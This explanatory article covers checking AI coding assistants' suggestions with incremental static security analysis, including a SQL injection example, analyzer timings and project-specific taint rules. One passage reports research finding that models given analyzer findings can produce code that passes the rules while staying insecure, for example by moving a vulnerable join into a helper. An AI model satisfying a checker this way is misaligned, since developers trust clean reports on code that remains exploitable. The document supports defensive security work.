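# Checking AI-generated code with incremental static security analysis before it is accepted

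## What does it mean to check an AI code suggestion before it is accepted?

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write code for a software developer. Its output, from one line to a change across several files, is a suggestion until it enters the project. Many suggestions contain security flaws that a developer can miss when reading quickly. A static analyzer, which examines source code for faults without running it, can search for these flaws automatically. Most security analyzers examine a complete system in one long run. An incremental analyzer keeps its earlier results and recomputes only what an edit could have changed, which can cut the wait to seconds. At that speed, it could check a suggestion before the developer accepts it and return the result to the model, which could then try again.

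### How assistants deliver code

Developers now use three kinds of AI coding assistants, often inside the same product, and "acceptance" means something different in each. The oldest kind completes code as the developer types. Chat assistants came next, followed by *agents*, which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates to about 2025.

In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the assistant GitHub Copilot shows suggested code as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor, which may finish a line or add a whole block. It can also propose a follow-up edit elsewhere in the file. The developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or Escape to dismiss it. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* also describes commands that accept only the next word or line, so a developer could accept the line that reads a user's input and leave out the line that validates it.

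In a chat, the developer asks for something in ordinary language and the reply contains blocks of code. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Copilot Chat view features* lists three ways to use a block: apply it to a file with a button, insert it at the cursor, or copy it. The code is accepted when it moves from the reply into a file. A check that runs only when the developer clicks the apply button would miss code that developers copy by hand.

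A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop, with little supervision. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as changing "from driver to reviewer". It is harder to say when an agent's code is accepted. In some sessions, Visual Studio Code lists the agent's edits as pending, with Keep and Undo buttons. But as Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* points out, pending edits are already on the disk, so the developer's next test run uses them, and Keep does not commit them to the project's recorded history. Edits that an agent makes through terminal commands do not appear in the pending list. Agents that work on a remote machine deliver a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for other people to inspect. The changes are accepted when someone merges them into the shared code.

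In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub asks developers to check Copilot's pull requests thoroughly before merging them. If the project requires approvals, approval from the developer who gave Copilot the task does not count, so a second person has to review the pull request. Since September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code reviewer submit an approval that does count. This feature, which GitHub introduced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), is off by default. When it is on, a pull request can meet a one-approval rule without any person approving it.

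People are also reviewing fewer of an agent's individual actions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an "Allow all" setting that lets an agent edit files and run commands without asking. Anthropic went further in August 2026. On most subscription plans, new sessions of its agent Claude Code now send each action to an automatic classifier instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reason that users had approved 97% of the prompts anyway. The classifier checks for destructive or irreversible actions, which is a separate question from whether the code in an edit is open to attack.

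It is uncertain how much AI-generated code people still read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed a varied but not representative sample of 203 users of coding agents. About half (52%) reported that they carefully review most or all of the generated code, yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with it. Project records suggest less human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, the largest host of shared code. Some 61% had no recorded review, and AI tools alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, so about 16% of all the pull requests had a review comment from a person. People may have read more than that, since a developer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. Human-written pull requests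 often lack a recorded review too, and in projects that had both kinds, they lacked one slightly more often than the agents' did (35% against 29%).

Checking code "before acceptance" can therefore mean checking it before the keystroke that accepts it, before a paste or before a merge. If no person decides whether to accept the code, an automatic check may be the only examination it gets.

### A flawed suggestion and its repair

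A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, and each type has a number. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and the weakness arises when a program builds a query from text that an outsider controls, without neutralizing the characters that have a special meaning in SQL.

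Suppose a developer at a bank asks an assistant for code that looks up a customer's balance. The assistant suggests the following Java, adapted here from an example in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security:

```java
String name = request.getParameter("customerName");      // source
String sql = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'";
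ResultSet rs = connection.createStatement().executeQuery(sql);   // sink
```

The code works for ordinary names, but a visitor can type `x' OR 'a'='a` into the form. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database receives the condition `owner = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. The second half is always true, so the query returns every account. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue's entry for this weakness, uses a similar query to show that an attacker can also append a command that deletes the table's contents if the database server accepts several commands at once.

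The usual repair is a parameterized query:

```java
String name = request.getParameter("customerName");      // source
PreparedStatement stmt = connection.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?");
stmt.setString(1, name);          // the name travels as data
ResultSet rs = stmt.executeQuery();
```

Here the program defines the text of the query first and supplies the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as SQL. If the visitor types the same attack, the database searches for a customer named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds nobody.

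The comments in the code mark a source and a sink, two terms used throughout this kind of security analysis. A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters the program, here the web request. A *sink* is a place where that data can do harm, here the call that runs a string as SQL. A *sanitizer* is a step between them that makes the data safe, such as a function that puts an escape character before every quotation mark or one that rejects any value not on a fixed list. OWASP strongly discourages escaping as the main defence against SQL injection, because escaping rules differ between databases and no escaping method covers every situation. An analyzer that counts an escaping function as a sanitizer will therefore pass code that OWASP would advise rewriting.

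### Pattern rules and data-flow analysis

When an analyzer detects code that breaks one of its rules, it reports a *finding*, which gives the rule, the line and usually the CWE number. Analyzers produce findings in two main ways.

A pattern rule matches the text or syntax of code. For the flawed suggestion above, a rule might report any call to `executeQuery` whose argument is a string the program has just built with a plus sign. Pattern rules are quick to run and easy to write, and this one would catch the flaw. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) use two analyzers that work largely by matching patterns, Bandit and Semgrep.

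An assistant can also easily evade the rule by accident. If it moves the joining into a helper function in another file, the suggestion becomes `executeQuery(balanceQuery(name))`. The program is just as vulnerable, but the rule does not match because there is no plus sign near the call. The rule also raises a false alarm when the joined pieces are all constants that the programmer wrote, which no visitor can influence.

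Data-flow analysis instead follows values through the program, and taint analysis is its most important form for security. In the version with the helper function, the analyzer would mark the result of `getParameter` as tainted, then follow it into the variable `name` and from there into `balanceQuery`. Joining a tainted string to a constant produces a tainted string, so the function's return value is tainted too. That value reaches `executeQuery`, a sink, without passing through a sanitizer, so the analyzer would report a finding. In the parameterized version, the only text that reaches the database as SQL is a constant, so there is nothing to report. CodeQL, which GitHub owns, is a well-known analyzer of this type.

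Following a value through a program takes time because the analyzer has to determine which function each call leads to and what that function does with its arguments, often deep inside libraries that the developer never opens. An incremental analyzer is designed to avoid repeating this work. The analyzer also needs the right lists of sources and sinks. Lunghi and colleagues note that even mature taint analyzers raise false alarms and miss flaws when a fixed list does not fit the application.

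Some flaws leave nothing for either method to detect. The parameterized query above is free of SQL injection, but it returns the balance of any customer named in the request. Unless the program first confirms that the visitor is that customer, any visitor can read any customer's balance. An analyzer can detect the missing check only if someone has specified where it is required.

### Precision, recall and the security oracle

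Precision and recall measure how far a developer can rely on an analyzer. Precision is the share of its findings that are real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. Studies of generated code often count whole programs instead of individual findings, as Lunghi and colleagues do, but they calculate both measures the same way.

Take 100 suggestions, of which 40 have a real flaw. The analyzer flags 50 of them, and 30 of those 50 are among the flawed ones. Then

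- precision = 30 / 50 = 60%
- recall = 30 / 40 = 75%

The analyzer wrongly flags twenty sound suggestions and misses ten flawed ones. Whether 60% is a good precision depends on how common flaws were among the suggestions. Flagging suggestions at random would have given 40%, so the warnings are informative, but less so than 60% might seem on its own. Before a suggestion is accepted, a false alarm may lead the model to rewrite sound code, whereas a missed flaw appears to have been checked and found safe.

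To calculate either number, a study needs a *security oracle*, which is a way to decide which programs are actually insecure. The oracle can be a set of tests, an attack that succeeds or fails against the running program, or a judge. It should be independent of the analyzer under study, because code written to satisfy an analyzer's rules will score well when the same analyzer is used to evaluate it.

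### Three claims

The case for checking suggestions before acceptance combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for all.

The first is that the analysis finishes soon enough to fit between the suggestion and its acceptance. In *Continuous Flow Analysis to Detect Security Problems*, Reiss (2019) built a Java analyzer called FAIT and ran it on a small, deliberately insecure web server. The initial analysis took about 10 seconds, and updating the results after each edit took less than a second. This is good evidence of speed for a program of that size, but it doesn't show whether people or models write better code as a result.

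There is also the safety claim, that the code people end up accepting is more secure. For this to hold, the analyzer must find the flaw, someone or something must fix it, and the program must still work afterwards. Lunghi and colleagues measured the gap between clean reports and secure code. They compared several ways of giving a model the analyzer's findings with the same model working unaided, using a benchmark of Python tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag the solutions. The share of programs that worked and had no findings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share judged both working and secure rose significantly in only 2. The independent judge was a language model whose verdicts the researchers had compared with those of human experts. The same gap could arise with the helper function above if a model moved the join into `balanceQuery`, because the pattern rule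 would no longer flag the code but the flaw would remain.

Checking can also make code safer but slower to generate. One of those two gains came from a method that runs the analyzer after every line, used with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Across three benchmarks, the model alone took one to three seconds to generate code, and with this method it took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. A developer waiting for a completion would notice the delay, but it would hardly matter for an agent that works for an hour.

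The remaining claim concerns whether an assistant that has received a finding about one query writes the next one with parameters. This could happen in two ways. The finding can stay in the model's context, the text the model receives with each request, and influence suggestions for as long as it remains there. A new session starts without it unless the developer or the tool has stored it somewhere. Alternatively, someone can use findings to train the model, which changes the model itself but requires a kind of access that customers of a hosted model usually lack. Without either, an assistant could repair every flagged query and still repeat the same flaw in its first drafts. The accepted code might still be safe, because the check would catch the flaw each time. Even if findings became rarer, that would not show that the model had stopped producing the flaw, since it might have started writing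 it in ways that the rules do not match.

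## How can a security analysis rerun within seconds of an edit?

Without incremental analysis, checking a small edit takes as long as checking a large one. On one Go project, a CodeQL scan took about six minutes. A developer who then corrected only a typo in a comment would wait another six minutes for identical results, according to *Incremental CodeQL* by GitHub Next, GitHub's research group. The project had only 10,000 lines, according to Szabó (2023), *Incrementalizing Production CodeQL Analyses*.

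### Why whole-program analysis is slow

Much of the work is analyzing library code. Reiss tried FAIT on an insecure web server with only 12 files, but FAIT analyzed 1,190 classes.

The hard part is working out where data can go. A Java call such as `statement.executeQuery(sql)` runs different code depending on the class of the object in `statement`, so the analyzer has to determine which objects can reach that line, which depends on the other calls the program makes. Two variables can also refer to the same object, so tainted text stored through one can be read through the other. *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference* (Karimipour, Das and colleagues, 2025) identifies these two problems as the main obstacle to analyzing large programs. It cites one precise analysis that needed more than three hours and 153 GB of memory for Java's standard library.

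Greater precision also makes the analysis slower. Suppose a program calls the helper function `balanceQuery` twice, once with a visitor's text and once with a constant. An analyzer that examines the function once for both calls must treat both results as possibly tainted, so it raises a false alarm on the harmless call. It can avoid this by examining the function separately for each call, an approach called context sensitivity, but then it has to repeat its work on `balanceQuery` and on every function that `balanceQuery` calls.

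An incremental analyzer can skip most of this work only if most of its earlier results survive an edit. They may not, because if an edit makes one function return tainted text, the results for its callers may change, and then those for the callers' callers. Szabó tested how far changes spread in *spree*, an online shop with about 73,000 lines of Ruby. CodeQL stores what it derives about a program as rows in a database, and a demanding version of its SQL injection analysis produced about 217 million rows. At first, even small commits seemed to change nearly all of them, because CodeQL numbers the elements of a program in order and one inserted line shifts every later number. When Szabó gave the elements stable identifiers, commits of up to 1,000 lines typically changed 5% of the rows or less.

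### How FAIT computes its first results

FAIT steps through a program's instructions without running it, using descriptions of values in place of real ones. This is called abstract interpretation. The description of a string includes its type, a taint label and its origins (the places in the program where it could have been created). For the SQL check, Reiss labelled three kinds of user input as tainted and declared that the query call accepts only untainted text. When the program joins a tainted string to anything else, the result becomes "fully tainted", a label that no later sanitizer can remove. This makes sense for SQL because a sanitizer can't separate the user's text from the query around it after the join.

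For every point in the program that execution can reach, FAIT stores a state, which holds the descriptions of all the local variables there. It also keeps a work queue of points that it still has to examine, beginning with the program's entry points and its unit tests. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a point from the queue and look up its state.
2. Interpret the instruction there, which gives one or more next points, each with a new state.
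3. Merge each new state with the one already stored at that point.
4. If the merge changed the stored state, put that point in the queue.

A merge keeps every possibility from both states. If one branch of an `if` statement sets `sql` to a constant and the other builds it from a visitor's text, then `sql` may be tainted after the branches meet. FAIT does not record which branch led to which value, so it can raise a false alarm about a query that runs only after the branch that sets the constant. The process ends because merges can only add taint labels, and there are only a few labels to add. Eventually the merges stop changing the states, and the queue empties.

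FAIT applies similar rules across methods. When a call passes new kinds of arguments, FAIT queues the called method. When a method's return value changes, it queues the places that call the method, and when the description of a field changes, it queues every read of that field. This requires storing where each method is called and where each field is read. FAIT later uses the same records to find what an edit can affect.

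Reiss made several compromises for speed. By default, FAIT analyzes each library method once for all its callers. Within the application, it analyzes a method separately for each object on which the program calls it, so two calls on the same object share one analysis. The false alarm about `balanceQuery` described above would therefore occur if both calls used the same object, unless the developer asked for a finer analysis of that method in FAIT's rule file. FAIT also simulates the effects of Java's lists, maps and string builders, because interpreting their code is slow.

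### What happens after an edit

Take the bank's balance lookup again, with the query in a helper function. Suppose the helper is still a stub that returns a fixed query for a test customer, and the developer asks an assistant to write the real one:

```java
// BalancePage.java, unchanged
String name = request.getParameter("customerName");                  // source
ResultSet rs = statement.executeQuery(queries.balanceQuery(name));   // sink

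// Queries.java, before the edit
String balanceQuery(String name) {
    return "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = 'test'";
}

// Queries.java, after the edit
String balanceQuery(String name) {
    return "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'";
}
```

Before the edit there is no finding, since the text that reaches the database is a constant. FAIT tracks changes by file, and once the code compiles again, it updates its results as follows:

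1. It deletes its record of the call to `balanceQuery`, because that method is in the changed file. If `balanceQuery` had called other methods that nothing else used, their records would go too.
2. It deletes the value that the old method created, the constant query, from every state and field that contained it.
3. It queues the line in `BalancePage.java` that calls `balanceQuery`. It would also queue every read of a field defined in `Queries.java`, if there were any.
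4. It interprets the queued line. The stored state there already marks `name` as tainted, so FAIT does not have to retrace how the web request arrived. It creates a new record for `balanceQuery` with a tainted argument.
5. It interprets the new body, where joining `name` to the constants gives a fully tainted string. The method's return value has changed, so FAIT queues the calling line again.
6. It finds that fully tainted text now reaches `executeQuery`, records a finding there, and carries on until the queue is empty.

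The finding appears in `BalancePage.java`, although the assistant changed only `Queries.java`. A tool that scanned only the changed file would find neither the source nor the sink.

### How long FAIT's updates take

Reiss timed these updates on eight Java projects: the insecure web server, called *javasecurity*, and seven web applications from Securibench, a collection of programs with security flaws. In each test, he marked one file as changed in FAIT and timed the update. He did this for every file in the smaller projects and for about 50 randomly chosen files in each larger one. The table gives the results in seconds.

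| Project | Lines of code | Recompiling (mean) | Clearing old results (mean) | Reanalysis (median) | Reanalysis (mean) | Reanalysis (slowest file) | Whole update (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| javasecurity | 2,065 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| blueblog | 4,434 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| personalblog | 6,219 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 0.07 | 2.93 | 9.23 | 4.24 |
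| webgoat | 8,715 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 3.56 | 1.32 |
| jboard | 10,375 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 0.05 | 2.33 | 9.82 | 4.09 |
| pebble | 43,092 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.27 |
| snipsnap | 48,199 | 1.41 | 4.17 | 0.06 | 3.46 | 12.17 | 9.04 |
| roller | 48,292 | 1.43 | 4.40 | 0.17 | 6.61 | 23.69 | 12.44 |

The median reanalysis took between 35 and 172 milliseconds, but the average update took between 0.3 and 12.4 seconds. In the *roller* project, for example, FAIT first spent an average of 1.4 seconds recompiling, then 4.4 seconds clearing out old results, because it scans all its stored calls and values to find the ones to delete. The scan time depends on the size of the whole program, however small the edit. A typical file in *roller* therefore takes about six seconds to update, and reanalysis is a small fraction of that time.

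A minority of slow files makes the average twice as high. These are usually files where data flows begin, so FAIT has to follow their values through much of the program again. The slowest took almost half as long as analyzing all of *roller* from the start.

The number of lines in a project doesn't reliably predict how long an update takes. The *pebble* project has seven times as much code as *personalblog*, but its analysis updates in about half the time. In the initial analysis, FAIT interpreted twice as many instructions for *personalblog* as for *pebble*, many of them in libraries.

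Reiss calls the times for the larger projects "marginal for immediate feedback" and suggests that FAIT could shorten them by keeping an index of which results depend on which code, instead of scanning everything, and by updating single methods instead of whole files. On FAIT's own code, about 130,000 lines, updates typically took only one to two seconds, though Reiss mostly ran such tests without checking for security problems.

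These figures are less certain for real edits than for repeated runs. Reiss never altered the files, arguing that this made no difference because FAIT discards and reanalyzes the whole file whatever the change. That seems right for the time spent clearing old results, but a real edit can also call a library the program has never used, which FAIT would then have to analyze for the first time. Each test also involved only one file, and no AI assistant wrote any of the code. The Securibench programs were more than ten years old by 2019. Reiss tried the current version of *webgoat*, but it changes its own code while running, in a way that static analysis can hardly handle.

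FAIT raised few false alarms despite its speed. Of the 40 problems it reported in the Securibench projects, Reiss judged 38 justified, a precision of 95%. He examined the findings himself and counted a finding as justified if it was a possible problem under the rules he had written. The number of flaws FAIT missed is harder to determine. It flagged every sink that an earlier study of the same programs had reported, and every flaw of the relevant types that Reiss knew of in *javasecurity*, but neither comparison covers flaws that nobody had found.

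### Whether an update matches a full run

A sound analysis accounts for everything a program could do, so it cannot miss a flaw of the kind it checks for. Reiss describes FAIT as "basically sound" but lists some exceptions. For example, it can miss a change that one thread makes to an object while another thread is using it. According to Reiss, the incremental update is as sound as the full analysis, but its findings can differ slightly. The update may keep separate records for calls that a full run would merge, which makes it more precise. But it can also leave old information in fields and collections, causing false alarms.

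Suppose the bank's program had stored the vulnerable query in a field before running it. After a correct repair, FAIT might still report the flaw because of what it had recorded for that field. A developer who suspected this could rerun the full analysis.

In *Interactive Abstract Interpretation*, Erhard, Saan and colleagues (2022) measured how much such leftovers reduce precision in Goblint, their analyzer for multithreaded C programs. In a small example, a global variable can be 0 or 1, and an edit replaces the 1 with a 2. A full run finds that the variable can be 0 or 2, but the update adds the new value to the old ones and gives 0, 1 or 2. To see how such errors build up, they updated Goblint's results through 17 series of successive commits and compared them with full runs. In 14 series, the updated results were less precise at no more than 5% of program points. One series lost precision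 at 15 to 20% of points, and two at more than 60%, in one case after only two updates. Goblint can avoid some of this loss by resetting selected values before an update, but that takes more time.

Only some incremental designs produce leftover results. In *Efficiently updating IDE-based data-flow analyses in response to incremental program changes*, Arzt and Bodden (2013) compared updates from their tool Reviser with full runs and found identical results in every test. Szabó built an incremental version of CodeQL and confirmed automatically that its results matched those of the ordinary version. An assistant that receives findings after each edit would benefit from such exact results, since a session can involve dozens of successive updates.

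### Other ways to avoid a full run

Reviser works for analyses that can be expressed as a search through a graph. Each node pairs a statement with a fact, such as "`name` is tainted here", and an edge shows that one fact leads to another. A flaw exists if a path connects a source to a sink. After an edit, Reviser compares the old and new code statement by statement and marks every statement that execution can reach from a changed one. It then clears the results for those statements and recomputes them from the last point that the edit could not have affected.

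Arzt and Bodden tested Reviser on 25 recent commits to each of several Java projects, with an analysis that tracks where variables get their values. Updates took about 65% less time than a full run for JUnit, a testing tool, and about 75% less for Soot, an analysis framework. But updates for JUnit took 46 seconds on average, and Reviser spent about 30 of those working out what had changed. For Soot, that step took 10 of the 12 seconds. As with FAIT, the bookkeeping took longer than the analysis. The times exclude building the map of calls between methods, which Reviser does from scratch after every change.

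Another approach is to change the order of the work. Bodden (2017), in *New paper on Just-in-time Code Analysis*, describes a taint analyzer for Android apps that starts in the code the programmer just edited and searches outward from there. *Just-in-Time Static Analysis*, by Nguyen Quang Do, Ali and colleagues, calls the tool Cheetah and reports a user study in which developers fixed data leaks twice as fast with it as with an equivalent analyzer that reports all its results at the end. The complete analysis is no faster, as Erhard and colleagues point out. This matters if the analyzer has to approve a suggestion, because the absence of early findings is little evidence that the code is safe. In the bank example, the edited helper contains neither a source nor a sink, so a finding could appear only after the search had reached the page that calls it. Reiss estimated that FAIT delivers complete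 updates in about the time Cheetah takes to deliver its first, partial results, though the two ran on different machines.

Infer, an analyzer used at Facebook, stores a summary of what each procedure does. It mainly looks for memory errors, but summaries can also describe taint. A summary of the new `balanceQuery` might be "returns text that contains the argument". When a procedure changes, Infer recomputes its summary and reanalyzes the procedures that the change affects. If the developer only renamed a variable inside `balanceQuery`, its summary would stay the same and its callers would not need to be reanalyzed. But a summary has to hold for every possible caller. Erhard and colleagues argue that sound summaries therefore either are coarse, which causes false alarms, or take a great deal of computation.

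Goblint achieves a similar saving without general summaries. It records which results depend on which others, and after an edit it first recomputes only the changed function, for the situations in which the program calls it. If the function's result is unchanged, Goblint doesn't reanalyze the callers, whereas FAIT always queues them. Erhard and colleagues tested this on *zstd*, a compression program with about 22,000 lines of C, using 183 commits of at most 50 changed lines. For at least three quarters of the commits, the update took about 2% of the time of a full run. A full run took 3,000 to 5,000 seconds, so 2% is still one to two minutes. On a program half the size, with a full run of under five minutes, updates took 14 to 26 seconds. The researchers also had to produce warnings incrementally, because otherwise the updates would have taken more than twice as long.

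TaintTyper, a tool for Java by Karimipour and colleagues, treats taint as part of a variable's type instead of following data through the whole program. Each method's signature declares whether its arguments and result may be tainted, and the tool checks each method against the signatures of the methods it calls. After an edit, it only has to check the files that the compiler needs to recompile. If the signature of `balanceQuery` declared an untainted result, TaintTyper would report an error in the assistant's new version inside `Queries.java`, at the line that violates the signature. That may be easier for a model to act on than a finding in a file it never changed.

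On seven Java projects of 10,000 to 86,000 lines, TaintTyper checked all the code in 12 to 69 seconds, while CodeQL took 75 to 1,076 seconds. Rechecking five randomly chosen files in each of the two largest projects was 8.7 and 10.9 times faster than a full check, which works out to about eight and four seconds. Existing code has no taint declarations, so TaintTyper first has to infer them, which took between eight minutes and nearly six hours per project. It does this once, but new code also needs declarations, so an assistant would have to write them or the tool would have to infer more.

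TaintTyper's precision ranged from 50% to 100% across seven projects, better than CodeQL's on two, equal on two and worse on three. The known flaws in these projects were those that TaintTyper, CodeQL or a third tool had found. TaintTyper found all of them and CodeQL found between 11% and 89%, but this comparison is not decisive because it leaves out any flaws that all three tools missed. On older test programs with labelled flaws, TaintTyper missed 1 of 137 in one collection and 15 of 745 in another. It assumes that a library method without declarations returns tainted text only if it receives some, so it misses flaws when a library stores tainted data and returns it later.

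### Incremental CodeQL and Semgrep

CodeQL analyses are queries over a database that describes the program, written in a language that translates to Datalog, a logic language for databases. In principle, an incremental Datalog engine can update the results of any such query without changes to the query itself. But Szabó, Erdweg and Bergmann (2021) observed in *Incremental Whole-Program Analysis in Datalog with Lattices* that earlier incremental Datalog engines had been fast only for analyses that stay within a single procedure.

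For his 2023 prototype, Szabó translated CodeQL's queries to run on an existing incremental engine. The engine breaks a query into small operations and stores the result of each one, so it only has to pass a changed row of data through the operations that depend on it. On two Ruby projects of 6,000 and 9,000 lines, updates took around 15 seconds or less, and the time grew in proportion to the size of the commit. However, storing the results took more than 70 GB of memory, while GitHub's standard machines for such jobs had 7 GB. The first run also took over an hour. A mixed version, which left part of the work to the ordinary CodeQL engine, reduced the memory to about 22 GB and the first run to about 15 minutes, with updates still under a minute.

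Ordinary CodeQL could analyze these small projects from scratch in about a minute, so the practical gain was modest. The timings also exclude converting changed source code into database rows. The prototype mainly showed that update time can scale with the size of the change, even for a complex analysis. Szabó concluded that memory use needed more work before GitHub could offer incremental analysis to customers.

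GitHub has since introduced simpler forms of reuse. *Incremental security analysis with CodeQL is now available for all languages* (2025) announced that scans of pull requests evaluate only new or changed code. The gains were small for some languages, about 5% for C# and C/C++ and 20% for Go. *Faster incremental analysis with CodeQL in pull requests* (2026) describes a further change, introduced that March for five languages. CodeQL now builds a database for the changed code alone and combines it with a stored database for the rest of the project. Across more than 100,000 projects, scans that had taken over seven minutes became 70% faster on average for JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, 63% for Ruby, 51% for Java and 8% for C#. Scans that had taken less than three minutes became between 4% and 29% faster.

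Even if "70% faster" means a scan takes 70% less time, a seven-minute scan would still take about two minutes. That is fast enough for a pull request, but not for a suggestion on a developer's screen. The feature also ran only on GitHub's site, with CodeQL's default queries. Support for the command-line version, which a developer or an agent could run locally, was planned but not yet available.

Semgrep, which offers taint analysis as well as pattern rules, removed duplicated work from the taint analysis in its full scans. This cut the time within which 95% of scans finish from 10 minutes to 7 minutes 30 seconds, but the slowest 1% still took 35 minutes or more. These figures are for the largest and most difficult scans, so they give an idea of how long a full taint analysis can take, but not how long a typical one does.

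### What a large suggestion does to the timings

The effect of a suggestion's size on the wait depends on the tool's design. FAIT takes as long to recheck a one-line completion as a rewrite of the entire file, because it discards the results for the whole file either way. In *roller*, the developer would wait about six seconds for either. This design has an advantage when an agent changes ten files, because FAIT processes all the changed files in one update and scans its stored results only once. The reanalysis would still take longer than for one file, especially if data flows begin in one of the ten. Reiss did not time such a case.

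Arzt and Bodden tested a large change, the upgrade of JUnit from version 4.10 to 4.11, which added 40 methods to existing classes, removed 28 and changed 87. Reviser's update took 205 seconds and a full run took 215, so reusing old results saved only 10 seconds. This was partly because of the amount of new code, but also because the upgrade altered `equals` and `hashCode` methods, which Java's own library calls in many places, and the effects spread to all of those callers. When another project reorganized its code into modules, one of Reviser's analyses took 20% longer to update its results than it had taken to compute them initially. An AI assistant could cause the same problem by changing a few lines of a widely used helper function.

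The results for *spree* are more encouraging, since most commits of up to 1,000 lines left at least 95% of the stored rows intact. An agent's change of a few hundred lines may therefore need little reanalysis, as long as it does not touch code that much of the program depends on. However, human developers wrote these commits, and agents may spread their edits differently.

An agent usually edits one file after another, so the analyzer could also update its results while the model is generating the next edit. This would shorten the wait at the end, although the program often does not compile between edits. Checking a suggestion before the developer accepts it adds work that none of these timings include. The analyzer has to treat the suggestion as part of the program and, if the developer rejects it, restore its previous results, either from a saved copy or through a second update. An assistant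 that offers several alternatives for the same line would multiply that work.

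## How are the security rules fitted to one application?

An analyzer's built-in rules list sources, sinks and sanitizers for popular libraries, but they cannot cover functions that a team wrote for its own project.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fitting the rules to each project helps detect memory leaks, where a program reserves memory and never releases it. With its standard rules, CodeQL found 3 of 50 known leaks in C and C++ projects. After the researchers gave it a list of the functions each project uses to reserve and release memory, it found 28. It missed the other 22, often because its queries do not follow memory that belongs to a field of a larger object.

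Generic rules also cause false alarms. On the multimedia project *gpac*, CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about pointers that might be null. Li and colleagues traced 4,827 of them to functions that, by project convention, never return null when used as intended, so their callers do not check for it.

Security rules depend on an application's conventions. Reiss uses the example of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a script in another visitor's browser. One application may clean text before storing it in the database, while another stores the raw text and cleans it before display. A rule that treats text from the database as safe will miss flaws in the second application, while a rule that treats it as unsafe will raise false alarms in the first. Applications also differ in which HTML tags they let users post and which roles they assign to users, such as customer or administrator.

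Public rule packs can miss every known vulnerability in an application. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep scanned four WordPress plugins with three public packs. It reported 19 issues but none of the known vulnerabilities. Custom rules might have done better.

### Taint labels for SQL injection

Reiss's analyzer FAIT reads its rules from XML resource files. FAIT includes a file for the standard Java library, other libraries can have their own, and the application's file overrides them all. To define a kind of taint, the developer lists its labels and specifies how they combine, how operations change them and when a mismatch is an error. Reiss needed at most 50 lines of XML for each annotation.

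The SQL check on his insecure web server then needed only four annotations. Three mark request data, URL data and cookies as `SqlTainted`, and the fourth marks the text passed to the SQL call as `SqlUntainted`. FAIT works out the labels of everything in between, using two more labels internally: `SqlFullyTainted`, which no sanitizer can remove, and `MaybeSqlTainted` for other data. The main rules are:

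| What the program does | Label of the result |
|---|---|
| Uses a constant or creates a new object | Untainted |
| Combines only untainted values | Untainted |
| Joins a tainted string to another string | Fully tainted |
| Performs another operation on a tainted value | Tainted |

If the application has a sanitizer, the developer can mark it in the resource file. The "fully tainted" label then makes the order of the steps matter. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has a function `escapeSql`, which puts an escape character before every quotation mark:

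```java
// Escape the name, then join: untainted, no finding
String q1 = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + escapeSql(name) + "'";

// Join, then escape everything: fully tainted, finding
String q2 = escapeSql("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'");
```

The team decides whether `q1` should pass. A team that follows OWASP's advice against escaping would leave `escapeSql` unmarked, and FAIT would report both lines.

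### An automaton for login state

Taint labels describe data, so they cannot express a rule such as "nobody reaches this page without logging in". For such rules, FAIT uses an automaton, a set of states and the named events that move the program between them. Reiss defined one for the web server in about 30 lines of XML. Three of its states, NONE, USER and ADMIN, represent the role that the server has verified so far, and the fourth is ERROR.

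The developer marks each event in the code with a call to an empty method, `KarmaEvent`, which has no effect when the program runs. Reiss needed seven marks. They show where the server starts to process a request, where it authenticates the user and where it checks for administrator access, and they also stand at each entry point that assumes the visitor already has one of these roles. In the bank's program, with invented event names, the marks might look like this:

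```java
void handle(Request r) {
    KarmaEvent("start");             // state: NONE
    if (validLogin(r)) {
        KarmaEvent("logged_in");     // state: USER
    }
    showBalance(r);                  // possible states: NONE or USER
}

void showBalance(Request r) {
    KarmaEvent("needs_user");        // moves to ERROR from NONE
    // ... query the database and show the result
}
```

FAIT merges these states the same way it merges taint labels, so it keeps both NONE and USER after the `if` statement. Because the state may be NONE, the `needs_user` event can lead to ERROR, and FAIT reports a finding. If the developer adds a branch that returns early when the login is invalid, only USER remains and the finding disappears. On the web server, FAIT used the automaton to find a path that bypassed authentication and to confirm that the other paths were correct.

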